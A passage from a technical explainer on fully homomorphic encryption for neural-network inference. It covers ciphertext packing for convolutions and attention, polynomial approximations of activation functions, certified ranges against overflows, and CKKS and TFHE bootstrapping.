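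Suppose an image is 32 pixels wide and its rows are stored one after another in the slots. The neighbour below each pixel is 32 slots further on, so one rotation by 32 lines up every pixel with the one below it. The convolution takes eight rotations for any image that fits in one ciphertext. At the edges, the server sets some weights to zero so that pixels from the opposite side aren't treated as neighbours.

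Ebel, Garimella and Reagen (2023) observe in *Orion* that convolution on packed ciphertexts is a form of the diagonal method. As a matrix, the convolution of a 32×32 image has 1,024 rows and columns, but only nine of its diagonals have nonzero entries.

Layers usually have many channels, which are parallel versions of the image, and each output channel is a sum of filtered input channels. A ciphertext with 32,768 slots can hold 32 channels of 1,024 pixels. To compute 32 output channels from 32 input channels, the server makes the eight shifted copies once, forms 32 weighted sums of the copies, and rotates all but one of the sums by a multiple of 1,024 to align the channels. This takes 39 rotations for 9,216 weights. Ran and colleagues call the rotations that make the copies inner rotations and those that align the channels outer rotations.

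Some layers also shrink the image by keeping every second pixel in each direction, which would leave three quarters of the slots empty. Packing schemes fill the gaps by interleaving four channels. Earlier systems needed one level for the convolution and a second to mask out the unwanted pixels, but *Orion* builds the mask into the weights and needs only one level.

*FEnc²* reduces the rotations further by spreading neighbouring pixels over several ciphertexts. It divides the image into square blocks and puts the top-left pixel of every block in one ciphertext, the pixel next to it in another, and so on. Many neighbours are then in the same slot of different ciphertexts, so the server can add them without rotating. But each ciphertext holds more channels, with fewer pixels from each, which increases the number of outer rotations. In a test layer with 9×9 filters, Ran and colleagues counted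 1,648 rotations for blocks of side 2, 1,008 for side 4 and 2,224 for side 8.

### When both matrices are encrypted

Transformers, the networks behind language models, require multiplying two encrypted matrices, which is harder than multiplying an encrypted matrix by a known one. The client's data is a matrix X with one row for each token (a word or part of a word). In the attention step, the server multiplies X by three known weight matrices to get Q, K and V. It then computes QKᵀ, a table that scores how relevant each token is to each other token. The softmax function turns each row of scores into proportions, and the server multiplies the resulting table by V. Q, K and V all depend on the client's data, so the server has them only as ciphertexts.

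Each multiplication now needs a key switch of its own, and the server can no longer shift the diagonals for free. Garimella and colleagues use a method that adds up products of columns and rows. Take the matrices with rows (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6), (7, 8), packed row by row as (1, 2, 3, 4) and (5, 6, 7, 8):

1. Mask out the first column of the first matrix, (1, 0, 3, 0), then rotate and add to get (1, 1, 3, 3).
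2. Mask out the first row of the second matrix, (5, 6, 0, 0), then rotate and add to get (5, 6, 5, 6).
3. Multiply the two: (5, 6, 15, 18).
4. Do the same with the second column and the second row: (2, 2, 4, 4) times (7, 8, 7, 8) is (14, 16, 28, 32).
5. Add the two products: (19, 22, 43, 50).

The masks use an extra level, so the product uses two levels, while a product with known weights uses one. For d × d matrices it takes d products of ciphertexts and 2d(1 + log₂ d) − 2 rotations, which is 894 rotations when d = 64. One such product for GPT-2, a small language model, took between 67 and 172 seconds on a 64-token text, depending on how many levels the ciphertexts still had.

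The extra level is avoidable. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MOAI*, encrypt each column of Q and K separately and use the identity

diag_j(QKᵀ) = Σ q_i · rot_j(k_i),

where q_i and k_i are the i-th columns. In slot r, the right-hand side adds up the products of row r of Q with row r + j of K, and that sum is the entry of QKᵀ in row r and column r + j. No masks are necessary. The result also arrives as diagonals, which is the form the diagonal method needs for the product with V.

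With this packing, products with known weights need no rotations. Each column of XW is a weighted sum of the columns of X, so the server only multiplies whole ciphertexts by single numbers and adds the results.

The disadvantage is that a column has only as many entries as the text has tokens. With 128 tokens, a column would fill 128 of 32,768 slots, so *MOAI* processes 256 texts together. It interleaves their columns, with the first entries of all 256 columns followed by all the second entries, and so on. One rotation by 256 slots then shifts every column by one place. If the columns were stored one after another, the same shift would take two rotations and two masks.

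Other recent designs reduce the number of key switches. *EncFormer* (2026) stores a set of rotated ciphertexts and reuses them throughout the attention product. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) merges the key switch after a multiplication with the one for the next rotation.

Longer texts make the problem worse, because QKᵀ has an entry for every pair of tokens. Bel-0, an encrypted language model from Belfort, handles at most 513 tokens per request, including its answer. According to Belfort's *Current limitations*, a longer context would require splitting the prompt and the stored results for earlier tokens across several ciphertexts and adapting the attention step to work across them.

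The weights may be encrypted too, for example if a hospital rents a server from one company and a model from another. *FAME* (2025), a hardware design for encrypted matrix products, assumes this setting. Every product in the network then multiplies two ciphertexts, which is slower than multiplying a ciphertext by a plaintext. The weights have to be encrypted under the same key as the data, so the model's owner has to trust the server not to pass them to the client, who could decrypt them.

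### Packing compilers and recent gains

The best packing for one layer is often not the best for the next, and changing it requires masks and rotations. Compilers for encrypted networks therefore choose the packing automatically. *HEIR* (2025), which describes the compiler project behind Kun's updates, represents a layout as a formula that assigns each matrix entry to a ciphertext and a slot. The compiler selects layouts and generates the rotations, masks and additions to convert between them.

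Ebel and colleagues compared their compiler with an earlier one, Fhelipe, on the small image classifier ResNet-20. Their compiler used 836 rotations instead of 1,428 and took 618 seconds in total instead of 1,468. The convolutions alone took 30 seconds instead of 335, a far larger reduction than the drop in rotations explains. They attribute the speedup to hoisting and to encoding the weights before inference instead of during it.

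Two results from 2026 go further:

| | Ran and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network | MobileNet, an image classifier | BERT-base, a language model, 128 tokens |
| Baseline | *Orion* | THOR |
| Rotations per input | 5,391 → 472 | 22,224 → 9,648 (matrix products only) |
| Time per input | 3,094 → 328 s | 602 → 284 s |
| Hardware | one processor (CPU) | one A100 graphics processor |

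Both new figures are averages over a batch of 16 images for MobileNet and 256 texts for BERT. A single image processed alone takes MobileNet 786 rotations. At 284 seconds per text, the BERT batch takes about 20 hours. A hospital with one record to process would wait just as long, with almost all the slots empty. It couldn't share the batch with other hospitals, because all the texts in a ciphertext are encrypted under one key.

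Zhang and colleagues took THOR's time from the THOR paper, which used the same model of graphics processor. Bootstrapping takes 228 of *MOAI*'s 284 seconds, so a faster matrix product alone could save at most the other 56.

CKKS slots hold complex numbers, but network data is real and leaves the imaginary parts empty. *Felid* (2026) uses them to reduce the number of rotations needed to multiply a 128×768 encrypted matrix by a 768×768 known one from 384 to 288. *DuetFHE* (2026) carries a second image in the imaginary parts through the whole of ResNet-20. Processing the pair takes 660 milliseconds, compared with 942 when the images are combined only for bootstrapping.

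### Products without slots

For large matrices, the server can avoid slots altogether. Bae, Cheon and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Homomorphic Linear Algebra with BLAS*, build on an earlier method that encrypts each column of a matrix M in the coefficients of a polynomial. The server writes the two halves of these ciphertexts as the columns of two ordinary matrices, B and A. Decryption is linear, so there is a matrix S, which depends only on the secret key, with

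S·A + B ≈ M.

Multiplying both sides on the right by a known weight matrix U gives S·(AU) + BU ≈ MU. The pair (BU, AU) therefore encrypts MU, and the server computes it with two ordinary matrix products modulo q, without rotations or key switches. It can run these products on the highly tuned software that scientists use for unencrypted matrices. For square matrices, Bae and colleagues report encrypted products 4 to 12 times slower than unencrypted ones. An earlier rotation-based product that they cite, of a known 256×256 matrix with an encrypted 256×8 one, was more than 100,000 times slower.

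When both matrices are encrypted, their method needs four ordinary products for large matrices, and a more flexible version needs eight. The method can lose some of its advantage on matrices smaller than the ring degree N. The results are in the coefficients, so the server must convert them to slots before applying an activation function to each number. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Matrix Arithmetic* (Gentry and Lee, 2026) presents a scheme meant to remove that conversion. It multiplies two encrypted matrices as a basic operation with a single key switch, and still allows slot-by-slot multiplication and rotations.

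## Replacing activation functions with polynomials

After each matrix product the network applies an activation function, and CKKS has no operation for that. ReLU, for instance, needs a comparison with zero, and the server can't branch on a number it can't see. Other parts of a network have the same problem:

- GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many language models use, multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal random variable falls below x.
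- Softmax and layer normalisation divide by numbers that depend on the client's data.
- A language model chooses its next token by comparing the scores of all the tokens in its vocabulary.

The server has to use polynomials that approximate the activation functions. Even ReLU does not equal any polynomial on an interval around zero, because it is 0 for every negative input, and a polynomial with infinitely many zeros is 0 everywhere.

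### Squaring

The simplest choice is x². Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues used it in 2016 in a network that classified handwritten digits with 99% accuracy. Squaring takes one multiplication and one level, and their network had only two activation layers.

In deeper networks, repeated squaring makes large values grow rapidly and small ones shrink toward zero. Ignoring the weights, four squarings turn 3 into 43,046,721 and 0.5 into 0.000015. The company can choose weights that scale the values back down, but a fixed weight that shrinks the large values also shrinks the small ones. Each squaring also roughly doubles the relative error. If the first value is 3.01 instead of 3, the fourth square is about 2.4 million, or 5.5%, too large.

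Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Precise Approximation of Convolutional Neural Networks for Homomorphically Encrypted Data*, replaced ReLU with x² in standard image classifiers with 11 to 110 layers, keeping the weights trained with ReLU. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, fell to around 10%, the same as guessing. Training the networks with x² from the start also failed because the gradients exploded, more so in deeper networks.

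### The best polynomial of a given degree

The usual way to find a better polynomial is minimax fitting. The designer fixes a degree and an interval and looks for the polynomial whose largest error on that interval is as small as possible. For ReLU on [−1, 1], the best quadratic is

x²/2 + x/2 + 1/16.

The polynomial is 1/16 too high at −1, 0 and 1, and 1/16 too low at −1/2 and 1/2. The error is smaller everywhere else in the interval.

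No other quadratic does better, because the error alternates in this way. A better one would have to lie below this one at −1, above it at −1/2, below it at 0, above it at 1/2 and below it at 1. The two curves would then cross four times, but two different quadratics cross at most twice. In general, the best polynomial of degree n reaches its largest error at n + 2 or more points, with alternating signs. The standard Remez algorithm starts with a guess at these points, solves for the polynomial whose errors there are equal in size and alternate in sign, moves the points to where the new error is largest, and repeats.

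For ReLU, the approximation error shrinks slowly as the polynomial's degree grows, because polynomials are smooth and ReLU has a corner at zero. Lee and colleagues found that halving the error requires roughly doubling the degree. An error of 2^(−6) takes degree 10, and an error of 2^(−10) takes about degree 150. By extrapolation, 2^(−13) would take degree 1,151.

Unlike ReLU, GELU has no corner, and the error of approximating it with a polynomial falls roughly exponentially with the degree. This advantage over ReLU shrinks on wider intervals, where GELU looks more like ReLU.

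### Approximating the sign

An accurate ReLU needs fewer multiplications if the server goes through the sign function, which is 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones:

ReLU(x) = x · (1 + sign(x))/2.

The server approximates the sign function by composing low-degree polynomials, each of which takes the previous one's output as its input. A simple example is f(x) = (3x − x³)/2, which leaves −1 and 1 where they are and pushes everything between them away from zero. Starting from 0.1 and applying f repeatedly gives 0.15, 0.22, 0.33, 0.47, 0.66, 0.85, 0.97 and 0.998. Together, these eight steps compute a polynomial of degree 6,561 using only 16 multiplications of ciphertexts.

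Lee and colleagues use steeper polynomials, each a minimax fit to the output range of the one before. The shortest chain for which they print coefficients has two polynomials of degree 7. Rounded, they are

p₁(x) = 7.304x − 34.683x³ + 59.860x⁵ − 31.876x⁷

p₂(x) = 2.401x − 2.631x³ + 1.549x⁵ − 0.331x⁷.

For x = 0.1, p₁ gives 0.696 and p₂ turns that into 1.011, close to the true sign, 1. The approximate ReLU is then 0.1005 instead of 0.1.

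For x = 0.01, the chain gives 0.174 instead of 1. Some error near zero is unavoidable, because the sign function jumps there and polynomials are continuous. Designers therefore leave a small gap around zero out of the fit, here from about −0.086 to 0.086. The gap causes little error in ReLU, because the approximate sign is multiplied by x, which is small there. ReLU(0.01) comes out as 0.0059 instead of 0.01, and the error stays below 2^(−7), or about 0.008, on the whole of [−1, 1].

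Inputs to an activation are often larger than 1. To cover [−B, B], the server divides x by B, applies the approximation and multiplies the result by B, which also multiplies the error by B. Lee and colleagues used B = 50 for CIFAR-10. They then tried chains of different lengths in ResNet-20, again with weights trained for ReLU:

| Degrees in the chain | Levels | Largest error on [−1, 1] | Accuracy |
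| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7, 7 | 7 | 2^(−7) | 10.00% |
| 7, 7, 13 | 11 | 2^(−10) | 19.96% |
| 7, 7, 27 | 12 | 2^(−11) | 80.91% |
| 15, 15, 27 | 14 | 2^(−13) | 88.01% |
| 15, 27, 29 | 15 | 2^(−14) | 88.41% |
| exact ReLU | – | 0 | 88.36% |

These tests used unencrypted images, so the figures include the polynomial's error but not the noise of encryption. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, the 15-level chain lowered the accuracy of the 152-layer ResNet from 78.31% to 77.52%. The polynomial network is a different function from the original, which complicates any later proof that the server computed the "right" answer.

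### Counting the levels

The highest term of a polynomial, a·x^d, is a product of d + 1 factors, namely the coefficient and d copies of x. Each level can at most double the number of factors in a product, so degree d needs at least log₂(d + 1) levels, rounded up. That is three levels for degree 7, four for degree 15 and five for degree 27. (A bare x² has no coefficient and gets by with one.)

The chain with degrees 15, 15 and 27 therefore uses 4 + 4 + 5 = 13 levels. The final multiplication by x uses one more. The factor 1/2 adds none, because the server can build it into the last polynomial's coefficients. One activation layer out of many thus uses 14 levels, about half of the 27 in the large ciphertext described earlier.

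A single polynomial of degree 1,151 would reach the same accuracy as the composition in only 11 levels, but it would need 70 products of ciphertexts instead of 25. Lee and colleagues warn that such high degrees also demand very precise arithmetic.

In *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning with Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Deep Neural Network* (2021), an encrypted version of ResNet-20 uses this 14-level ReLU. The server has to bootstrap twice for every ReLU layer, once in the middle and once at the end. (Some later systems evaluate the activation as part of the bootstrapping itself.)

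### Retraining with cheaper polynomials

The company can also use a cruder polynomial and retrain the network to compensate. With the 7-level chain, ten more passes over the training data raised the accuracy of Lee and colleagues' ResNet-20 from 10% to about 80%.

Training with polynomials is unstable because a value outside the fitted interval produces a huge output. Tong, Dang and colleagues (2024) report in *Accurate Low-Degree Polynomial Approximation of Non-Polynomial Operators for Fast Private Inference* that earlier methods failed to converge for degrees above 5. Their method replaces one activation layer at a time and retrains after each replacement. It also tunes each polynomial to the values that reach its layer, and alternates between training the polynomials' coefficients and the network's weights. During training it rescales each polynomial's inputs to [−1, 1], and for encrypted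 use it fixes the scale at the largest value seen.

On ImageNet, their ResNet-18 reached 69.4% accuracy with a chain of polynomials that uses eight levels to approximate the sign function. A ten-level chain from Lee and colleagues reached the same accuracy but made the encrypted network run 7.81 times slower.

*Pacifo* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reduces the activation to a single quadratic, nearly the one given above, which takes two levels. The simplified ResNet-20 is trained to imitate the outputs of the original and keeps 95% to 99% of its accuracy on several tasks. But the client computes the early layers unencrypted, with exact ReLU, and only the last layers run on the server. The result is therefore little evidence about how a network would perform with the quadratic everywhere.

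Retraining also requires the training data, which Lee and colleagues point out is often unavailable. Someone who has only the trained weights has to use the more accurate polynomials, which take more computation.

### Division and softmax

Normalisation layers keep a network's values in a steady range by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. Image networks commonly use batch normalisation, where both are constants after training, so the company can merge them into the weights of the preceding layer. Transformers use layer normalisation, which computes them from the current input, so the server has to approximate 1/√v for the encrypted variance v. Softmax also needs a division.

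Several systems divide with Goldschmidt's algorithm. To find 1/b for b between 0 and 2, write r = 1 − b and multiply

(1 + r)(1 + r²)(1 + r⁴)(1 + r⁸)…

Each further factor takes one squaring and one multiplication. For b = 0.5, four factors give 1.99997 instead of 2. For b = 0.01 they give only 14.9 instead of 100, and it takes ten factors to reach 99.997. Zhang and colleagues also found that the error grows rapidly when b is near zero in their encrypted BERT, so they keep the inputs away from zero and use at least ten iterations.

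Softmax turns scores x₁, …, xₙ into the proportions e^(x_i) / Σ e^(x_j). Ordinary software first subtracts the largest score, to keep the exponentials from growing too large, but finding the largest score requires comparisons. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (2026), which runs Llama 3 8B on encrypted text, the server subtracts a fixed number that is at least as large as the largest score. This doesn't change the result, because softmax only depends on differences between scores. The server then shrinks the scores by a power of two, so that a polynomial for the exponential only has to cover a short interval, and undoes the shrinking with the identity

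softmax(2x)_i = softmax(x)_i² / Σ softmax(x)_j².

To compute the softmax of the scores (2, 0), the server can start from the halved scores (1, 0), whose softmax is (0.731, 0.269). Squaring these values gives 0.534 and 0.072, and dividing the squares by their sum gives (0.881, 0.119), the softmax of (2, 0). To divide, the server approximates the inverse square root with a polynomial. Each row of scores has only one sum, so the server can evaluate the polynomial on a few small ciphertexts.

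*CGF-Softmax* (2026) reformulates softmax to avoid both the division and the maximum, with accuracy close to that of exact softmax on image transformers and one language model. In *GPU Acceleration of TFHE-Based High-Precision Nonlinear Layers for Encrypted LLM Inference* (2026), the server instead uses TFHE's table lookups for softmax and layer normalisation.

### Choosing the next token

At the end, a language model has a score for every token in its vocabulary. The simplest rule is argmax, which picks the token with the highest score. The server can find the larger of two numbers from the sign of their difference:

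max(a, b) = (a + b + (a − b)·sign(a − b))/2.

A knockout tournament among 32,768 tokens takes 15 rounds. At 14 levels per round, that is 210 levels for one token of text.

The server can also approximately pick out the largest score by applying the doubling identity repeatedly. Starting from (0.881, 0.119), it gets (0.982, 0.018) and then (0.9997, 0.0003). Two nearly equal scores take many more rounds to separate, for the same reason that the sign is hard to approximate near zero. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) presents a polynomial argmax that uses fewer ciphertext operations than earlier methods. It also presents an encrypted version of nucleus sampling, in which the model draws at random from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total.

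With plain random sampling, the server can avoid the tournament. It draws a random number u between 0 and 1, adds up the token probabilities in order, and picks the token at which the running total passes u. The server can compare all the running totals with u in parallel. *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* (2025) uses this method and reorders the vocabulary to make the result more stable.

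### Inputs outside the interval

All these approximations are accurate only on a fixed interval. *Degree-Constrained Interval Optimization for Minimax Polynomial Approximation in Homomorphic Encryption* (Woo, Ryu and Kim, 2026) fits a polynomial of degree 14 to ReLU on [−1, 1]. At x = 1.5, where ReLU is 1.5, the polynomial is off by about 4,090. If the next layer receives a number that large, its fourteenth power is around 10^50, far too large for the ciphertext's modulus. The value wraps around, as in the squaring example earlier, and the result is meaningless. The server can't see the error, and the client discovers it only after decrypting.

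A wider interval is safer but less accurate. For ReLU at a fixed polynomial degree, the error grows in proportion to the width. Woo and colleagues choose the width that minimises the average squared error for the expected distribution of inputs. They also add polynomials that imitate clipping, so that moderately large inputs end up near the edge of the interval. This makes the safe range wider but still limited, and the extra polynomials use more levels.

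Designers usually run the network on sample data and record the range of values at each activation. *Cachemir* (2026), a system for encrypted language models, sets the ranges for softmax and layer normalisation this way. Ebel and colleagues double the sampled ranges as a precaution.

Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026), in *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, tested how safe sampled ranges are. They call it an overflow event when an input pushes any value in the network outside the interval of its polynomial. Their main concern is an honest client who sends a legitimate input and gets back nonsense. To find such inputs, they take ordinary ones and search for small changes that move the values inside the network as far as possible from the middle of their intervals. For images, the changes are slight rotations, shifts and noise. The networks all use GELU:

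- For a small credit-scoring network, they set the ranges on half of the data and searched with the other half. Changes of up to 15% of each feature's range caused three overflows, or 0.05%.
- For a digit classifier, they set the ranges on one collection of handwritten digits (MNIST) and tested on another (USPS). Without any changes, 5.18% of the USPS digits overflowed. The search raised this to 12.3%.
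- For two CIFAR-10 classifiers, they tested on CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of similar photographs. None of the unchanged images overflowed. With rotations of up to 17 degrees and faint noise, 0.1% overflowed in the smaller network and 46.7% in the larger one.

The 46.7% is the success rate of a deliberate search, so it doesn't predict how often ordinary photographs would fail. The 5.18% is more worrying for a deployed service because nobody tampered with those digits. They just came from a different source, as a new hospital's scans would. Kern and colleagues also ran some of the overflowing digits through the encrypted network, and every one produced an arithmetic error.

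Their remedy is to prove the ranges instead of sampling them. They build the polynomial network layer by layer:

1. A neural-network verifier, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's values, finds an interval for each neuron that holds for every permitted input, such as every image with pixel values between 0 and 1.
2. The Remez algorithm fits a polynomial to the activation on that interval, and a separate calculation gives a guaranteed bound on its error.
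3. The verifier includes this error when it computes the intervals for the next layer.

By construction, no permitted input can cause an overflow. Another verification method then bounds how far the polynomial network's outputs can differ from the original network's.

Proven intervals are wider than sampled ones, which makes the polynomials less accurate. Kern and colleagues recover some of the loss by choosing GELU over ReLU and by fitting a separate polynomial for each neuron. The separate polynomials take no extra time, because the server can multiply a ciphertext by a different coefficient in each slot. On one benchmark they reduced the error bound by a factor of at least 4.7. The best GELU versions compare with the original networks as follows:

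| Network | Original accuracy | Certified accuracy | Typical outputs | Bound on output error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit scoring | 72.25% | 72.25% | −4.5 to 2.9 | 0.000004 |
| Digits, 4 layers | 98.93% | 98.93% | −18.9 to 25.0 | 0.0003 |
| CIFAR-10, smaller | 69.56% | 69.50% | −13.9 to 17.2 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10, larger | 77.28% | 75.13% | −14.7 to 20.3 | 18.64 |

For the first two networks, the error bound is so small that the polynomial version can change a prediction only when two classes are almost tied. For the larger CIFAR-10 network, the bound is about as large as the outputs, so it gives almost no assurance that the prediction is right, though the guarantee against overflow still holds. With ReLU, the bound for that network is 111, yet measured accuracy hardly changes, so the bounds are far larger than the typical error.

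The bounds cover the polynomials' errors but not the noise of CKKS. Kern and colleagues instead measured that noise on samples and found it small, at most about 0.0001 for the networks in the table. They also warn that the method sometimes produces polynomials with badly scaled coefficients, which reduce the precision of the encrypted computation.

The larger CIFAR-10 network uses polynomials of degree 247, each of which takes nine levels in Kern and colleagues' software, one more than the minimum. The whole network needs 66 levels. Because they don't use bootstrapping, they had to double the ring degree to 131,072 to fit all the levels into one ciphertext. An inference took 191 seconds on a laptop processor. They expect loose bounds on the much deeper networks used in modern image classification, unless they add bootstrapping and redesign the convolutions to reduce noise.

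## Bootstrapping, which lets the computation continue past a fixed depth

Kern and colleagues avoided bootstrapping by fitting all 66 levels of their network into one larger ciphertext, but this soon becomes impractical in deeper networks. ResNet-20 has 19 ReLU layers and uses nearly 300 levels, with 14 for each ReLU layer and one for each convolution. With 50-bit primes, that requires a modulus of about 15,000 bits and a ring degree N of about a million, and a single ciphertext would fill 4 gigabytes. With bootstrapping, the server can keep N at 65,536 and restore the levels whenever they run out.

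### Decrypting under encryption

The client could restore the levels by decrypting the ciphertext and encrypting the result again, but it would have to stay online and do this every few layers. Gentry's idea was to have the server refresh the ciphertext without seeing the message. Decryption is itself a computation, so the server can run it on encrypted inputs. The client uploads an encryption of its secret key s, and the server runs the decryption procedure with that encrypted key.

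Write c for the exhausted ciphertext and m for its message. The server knows c, so it can treat c as a constant and define g(s) = Dec(s, c) = m. Evaluating g on the encrypted key gives

Eval(g, Enc(s)) = Enc(g(s)) = Enc(m),

which is a new ciphertext for the same message. The noise in it comes from evaluating g, however noisy c was, as long as c still decrypted correctly. The scheme must be able to evaluate g with at least one multiplication to spare, or the server would never get any further with the network.

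In Gentry's glovebox analogy, the gloves go stiff after a minute, so Alice gives the worker a second locked box that contains the key to the first. The worker pushes the first box into the second through a one-way slot, unlocks it there using the second box's gloves, and continues working on the ring.

### Bootstrapping in CKKS

To decrypt a CKKS ciphertext, the client computes b + a·s and takes the remainder modulo q₀, the current modulus. Taking the remainder is the hard step for the server because it isn't a polynomial function.

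Suppose the server has used up its levels and is working modulo q₀ = 100,000. In the toy ring, with s = 1 − X, take b = 6,942 + 3,474X and a = 48,317 + 45,042X. Then

b + a·s = 100,301 + 199X,

which modulo 100,000 is 301 + 199X, the scaled message from the earlier example. To raise the modulus, the server keeps the same b and a but treats them as numbers modulo a much larger Q. The extra 100,000 no longer vanishes, so the ciphertext now encrypts 100,301 + 199X. In general it encrypts v + q₀·I, where v is the scaled message and I is a polynomial with small whole coefficients that the server doesn't know. The remaining steps remove q₀·I.

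(This is still Gentry's recipe. The pair (0, 1) decrypts to 0 + 1·s = s, so it counts as an encryption of s. Multiplying it by a and adding b gives back the pair (b, a).)

The unwanted multiples are in the coefficients, but the server can only compute on slots, so it has to move each coefficient into its own slot. The toy ring has one slot, which holds the polynomial's value at X = i, or 100,301 + 199i, and the server only has to separate the real and imaginary parts. For larger N it has to multiply the slots by a known matrix, with 32,768 rows when N = 65,536. With baby-step giant-step, that would take about 380 rotations and one level. But the matrix is a Fourier transform, so it splits into 15 sparse matrices, as in the fast Fourier transform. Merging these into four gives matrices with at most 31 nonzero diagonals each. The server then needs only about 36 rotations in total, but uses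 four levels instead of one. There are twice as many coefficients as slots, so the result is two ciphertexts.

To remove the multiple of q₀ from each slot, the server uses a sine, which repeats at regular intervals:

(q₀/2π) · sin(2πt/q₀).

For t = 100,301 this gives 300.98, close to 301. The sine is smooth, so a polynomial can approximate it. The server first approximates a cosine stretched by a factor of 8, which uses a polynomial of degree 30 and five levels. It then applies the identity cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1 three times, which uses three more levels. This step needs no rotations.

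Finally, the server applies the inverse transform to move the values from the slots back into the coefficients, which returns the message to its original slots.

The documentation for Lattigo, an open-source encryption library, lists default settings for all this on pkg.go.dev. The rotation counts in the table are estimates based on the number of diagonals.

| Step | Input | Output | Levels | Rotations |
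| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raise the modulus | v, modulo q₀ | v + q₀·I, modulo Q | 0 | 0 |
| Coefficients to slots | v + q₀·I in the coefficients | the same numbers in the slots of two ciphertexts | 4 | about 36 |
| Sine | v + q₀·I in the slots | v in the slots | 8 | 0 |
| Slots to coefficients | v in the slots | v in the coefficients of one ciphertext | 3 | about 42 |

The 15 levels of the bootstrap take up 821 of the 1,241 bits in the modulus, leaving nine levels of 40 bits for the network. The accurate ReLU from the previous section needs 14 levels. *EvalRound+ Bootstrapping and its Rigorous Analysis for CKKS Scheme* reduces the two transforms' modulus consumption by over 40%, which gives the network two to four more levels.

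### Precision and failures

With Lattigo's defaults, a bootstrapped value is accurate to 26.6 bits, an error of about one in 100 million. The sine causes some of this error because it is close to a straight line only near zero, so the message must be much smaller than q₀, by default 256 times smaller. If q₀ were only 2,000 in the example, the sine would return 258 instead of 301.

Applying an arcsine after the sine corrects this and allows messages as large as a quarter of q₀. In Lattigo, a version with a degree-7 arcsine polynomial reaches 32.1 bits of precision. The arcsine uses three more levels, leaving only five for the network. In the smaller ring with N = 32,768, the precision falls to 15.4 bits, and 110 bits of modulus remain instead of 420.

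Bootstrapping can also fail outright, because the polynomial for the sine is accurate only if the unknown multiple I stays within a fixed range, −15 to 15 by default. Each coefficient of a·s is computed by adding or subtracting one random number for each nonzero coefficient of the key, so I grows with the number of nonzero coefficients. If half of a key's 65,536 coefficients were nonzero, multiples above 50 would be common. Early implementations kept I small by using keys with only 64 nonzero coefficients, but attackers can exploit such sparse keys. Bossuat, Mouchet and colleagues, in *Efficient Bootstrapping for Approximate Homomorphic Encryption with Non-Sparse Keys*, cite an estimate that these keys are 128-bit secure at N = 65,536 only up to a modulus of 990 bits.

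Their own procedure used ordinary keys, took 18 seconds for 32,768 slots, and failed about once in 49,000 bootstraps. The ResNet-50 that Ebel and colleagues ran on ImageNet bootstraps 351 times per image, so at that rate about one image in 140 would come out wrong. Newer implementations switch the ciphertext to a sparse key just before raising the modulus and switch back right afterwards. The sparse key is safe at that point because the modulus is still small. With 32 nonzero coefficients in the temporary key, Lattigo's failure probability is about 2^(−139).

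### A lookup table in the exponent

TFHE bootstraps differently and can apply a function to the message at the same time. A TFHE ciphertext is a list of numbers a₁, …, aₙ and b, and the key is a list of bits s₁, …, sₙ. The sum b + a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ equals the scaled message plus noise. The server first rescales the ciphertext's numbers to work modulo 2N, so the sum becomes a position u between 0 and 2N − 1.

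Take N = 16 and four possible messages, 0 to 3, which stand for the values −1, 0, 1 and 2. Each message m covers four neighbouring positions, from 4m − 2 to 4m + 1, to leave room for noise. ReLU turns the four values into 0, 0, 1 and 2, and the server writes these results into the coefficients of a polynomial:

T = X⁶ + X⁷ + X⁸ + X⁹ + 2X¹⁰ + 2X¹¹ + 2X¹² + 2X¹³.

Message 2, which stands for the value 1, has its centre at position 8. With noise +1, the ciphertext gives u = 9. Multiplying T by X^(−9) makes the coefficient of X⁹ the constant term, and that coefficient is 1, the correct value of ReLU(1). Positions 6, 7 and 8 give the same answer, so noise from −2 to +1 does not change the result.

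The server has to do this without knowing u. It starts with T·X^(−b). Then, for every key bit sᵢ, it replaces its current polynomial A by

A + sᵢ·(X^(−aᵢ) − 1)·A,

using an encryption of sᵢ that the client has uploaded. If sᵢ is 0, A stays the same, and if sᵢ is 1, A becomes A·X^(−aᵢ). After the last bit the server has an encryption of T·X^(−u), and it extracts the first coefficient as a fresh TFHE ciphertext. This is again homomorphic decryption, carried out in the exponent of X. The new noise comes from the several hundred small products, one for each key bit, and doesn't depend on the noise in the input. Cryptographers call the procedure programmable bootstrapping, because the server can put any table into T.

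The method suits small whole numbers because every message needs its own stretch of coefficients. Each extra bit doubles the number of messages, so the polynomial has to grow. The rule X^N = −1 also means that positions from N upwards give the table with its signs reversed, so the server normally uses only half of the positions. Agulló-Domingo, Pascoe and colleagues (2026), in *High Throughput Meets Low Latency*, timed the TFHE-rs library on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. One bootstrap took 2.32 milliseconds for a 2-bit number, 4.03 for 4 bits and 15.73 for 6 bits. The ReLU in *Homomorphic ReLU with Full Domain Bootstrapping* (2026), which is designed for larger integers, takes 1.16 to 1.62 seconds for 7- to 11-bit numbers.

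Many networks already store their weights and activations as integers of a few bits (quantisation). For these networks, the table gives the exact activation, even if the activation function has a jump. But a weighted sum needs more bits than its terms. A sum of 100 products of 4-bit numbers can need 15 bits, so the designer has to use very small weights or round the sum before the lookup.

### The same trick in CKKS

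In CKKS, the sine step removes the unknown multiple of q₀ because the sine repeats every q₀, so it gives the same result for 301 and 100,301. Any function that repeats every q₀ does this, and it can also change the message. Functional bootstrapping replaces the sine with such a function. With a repeating version of ReLU, for example, the server gets a refreshed ciphertext with ReLU already applied.

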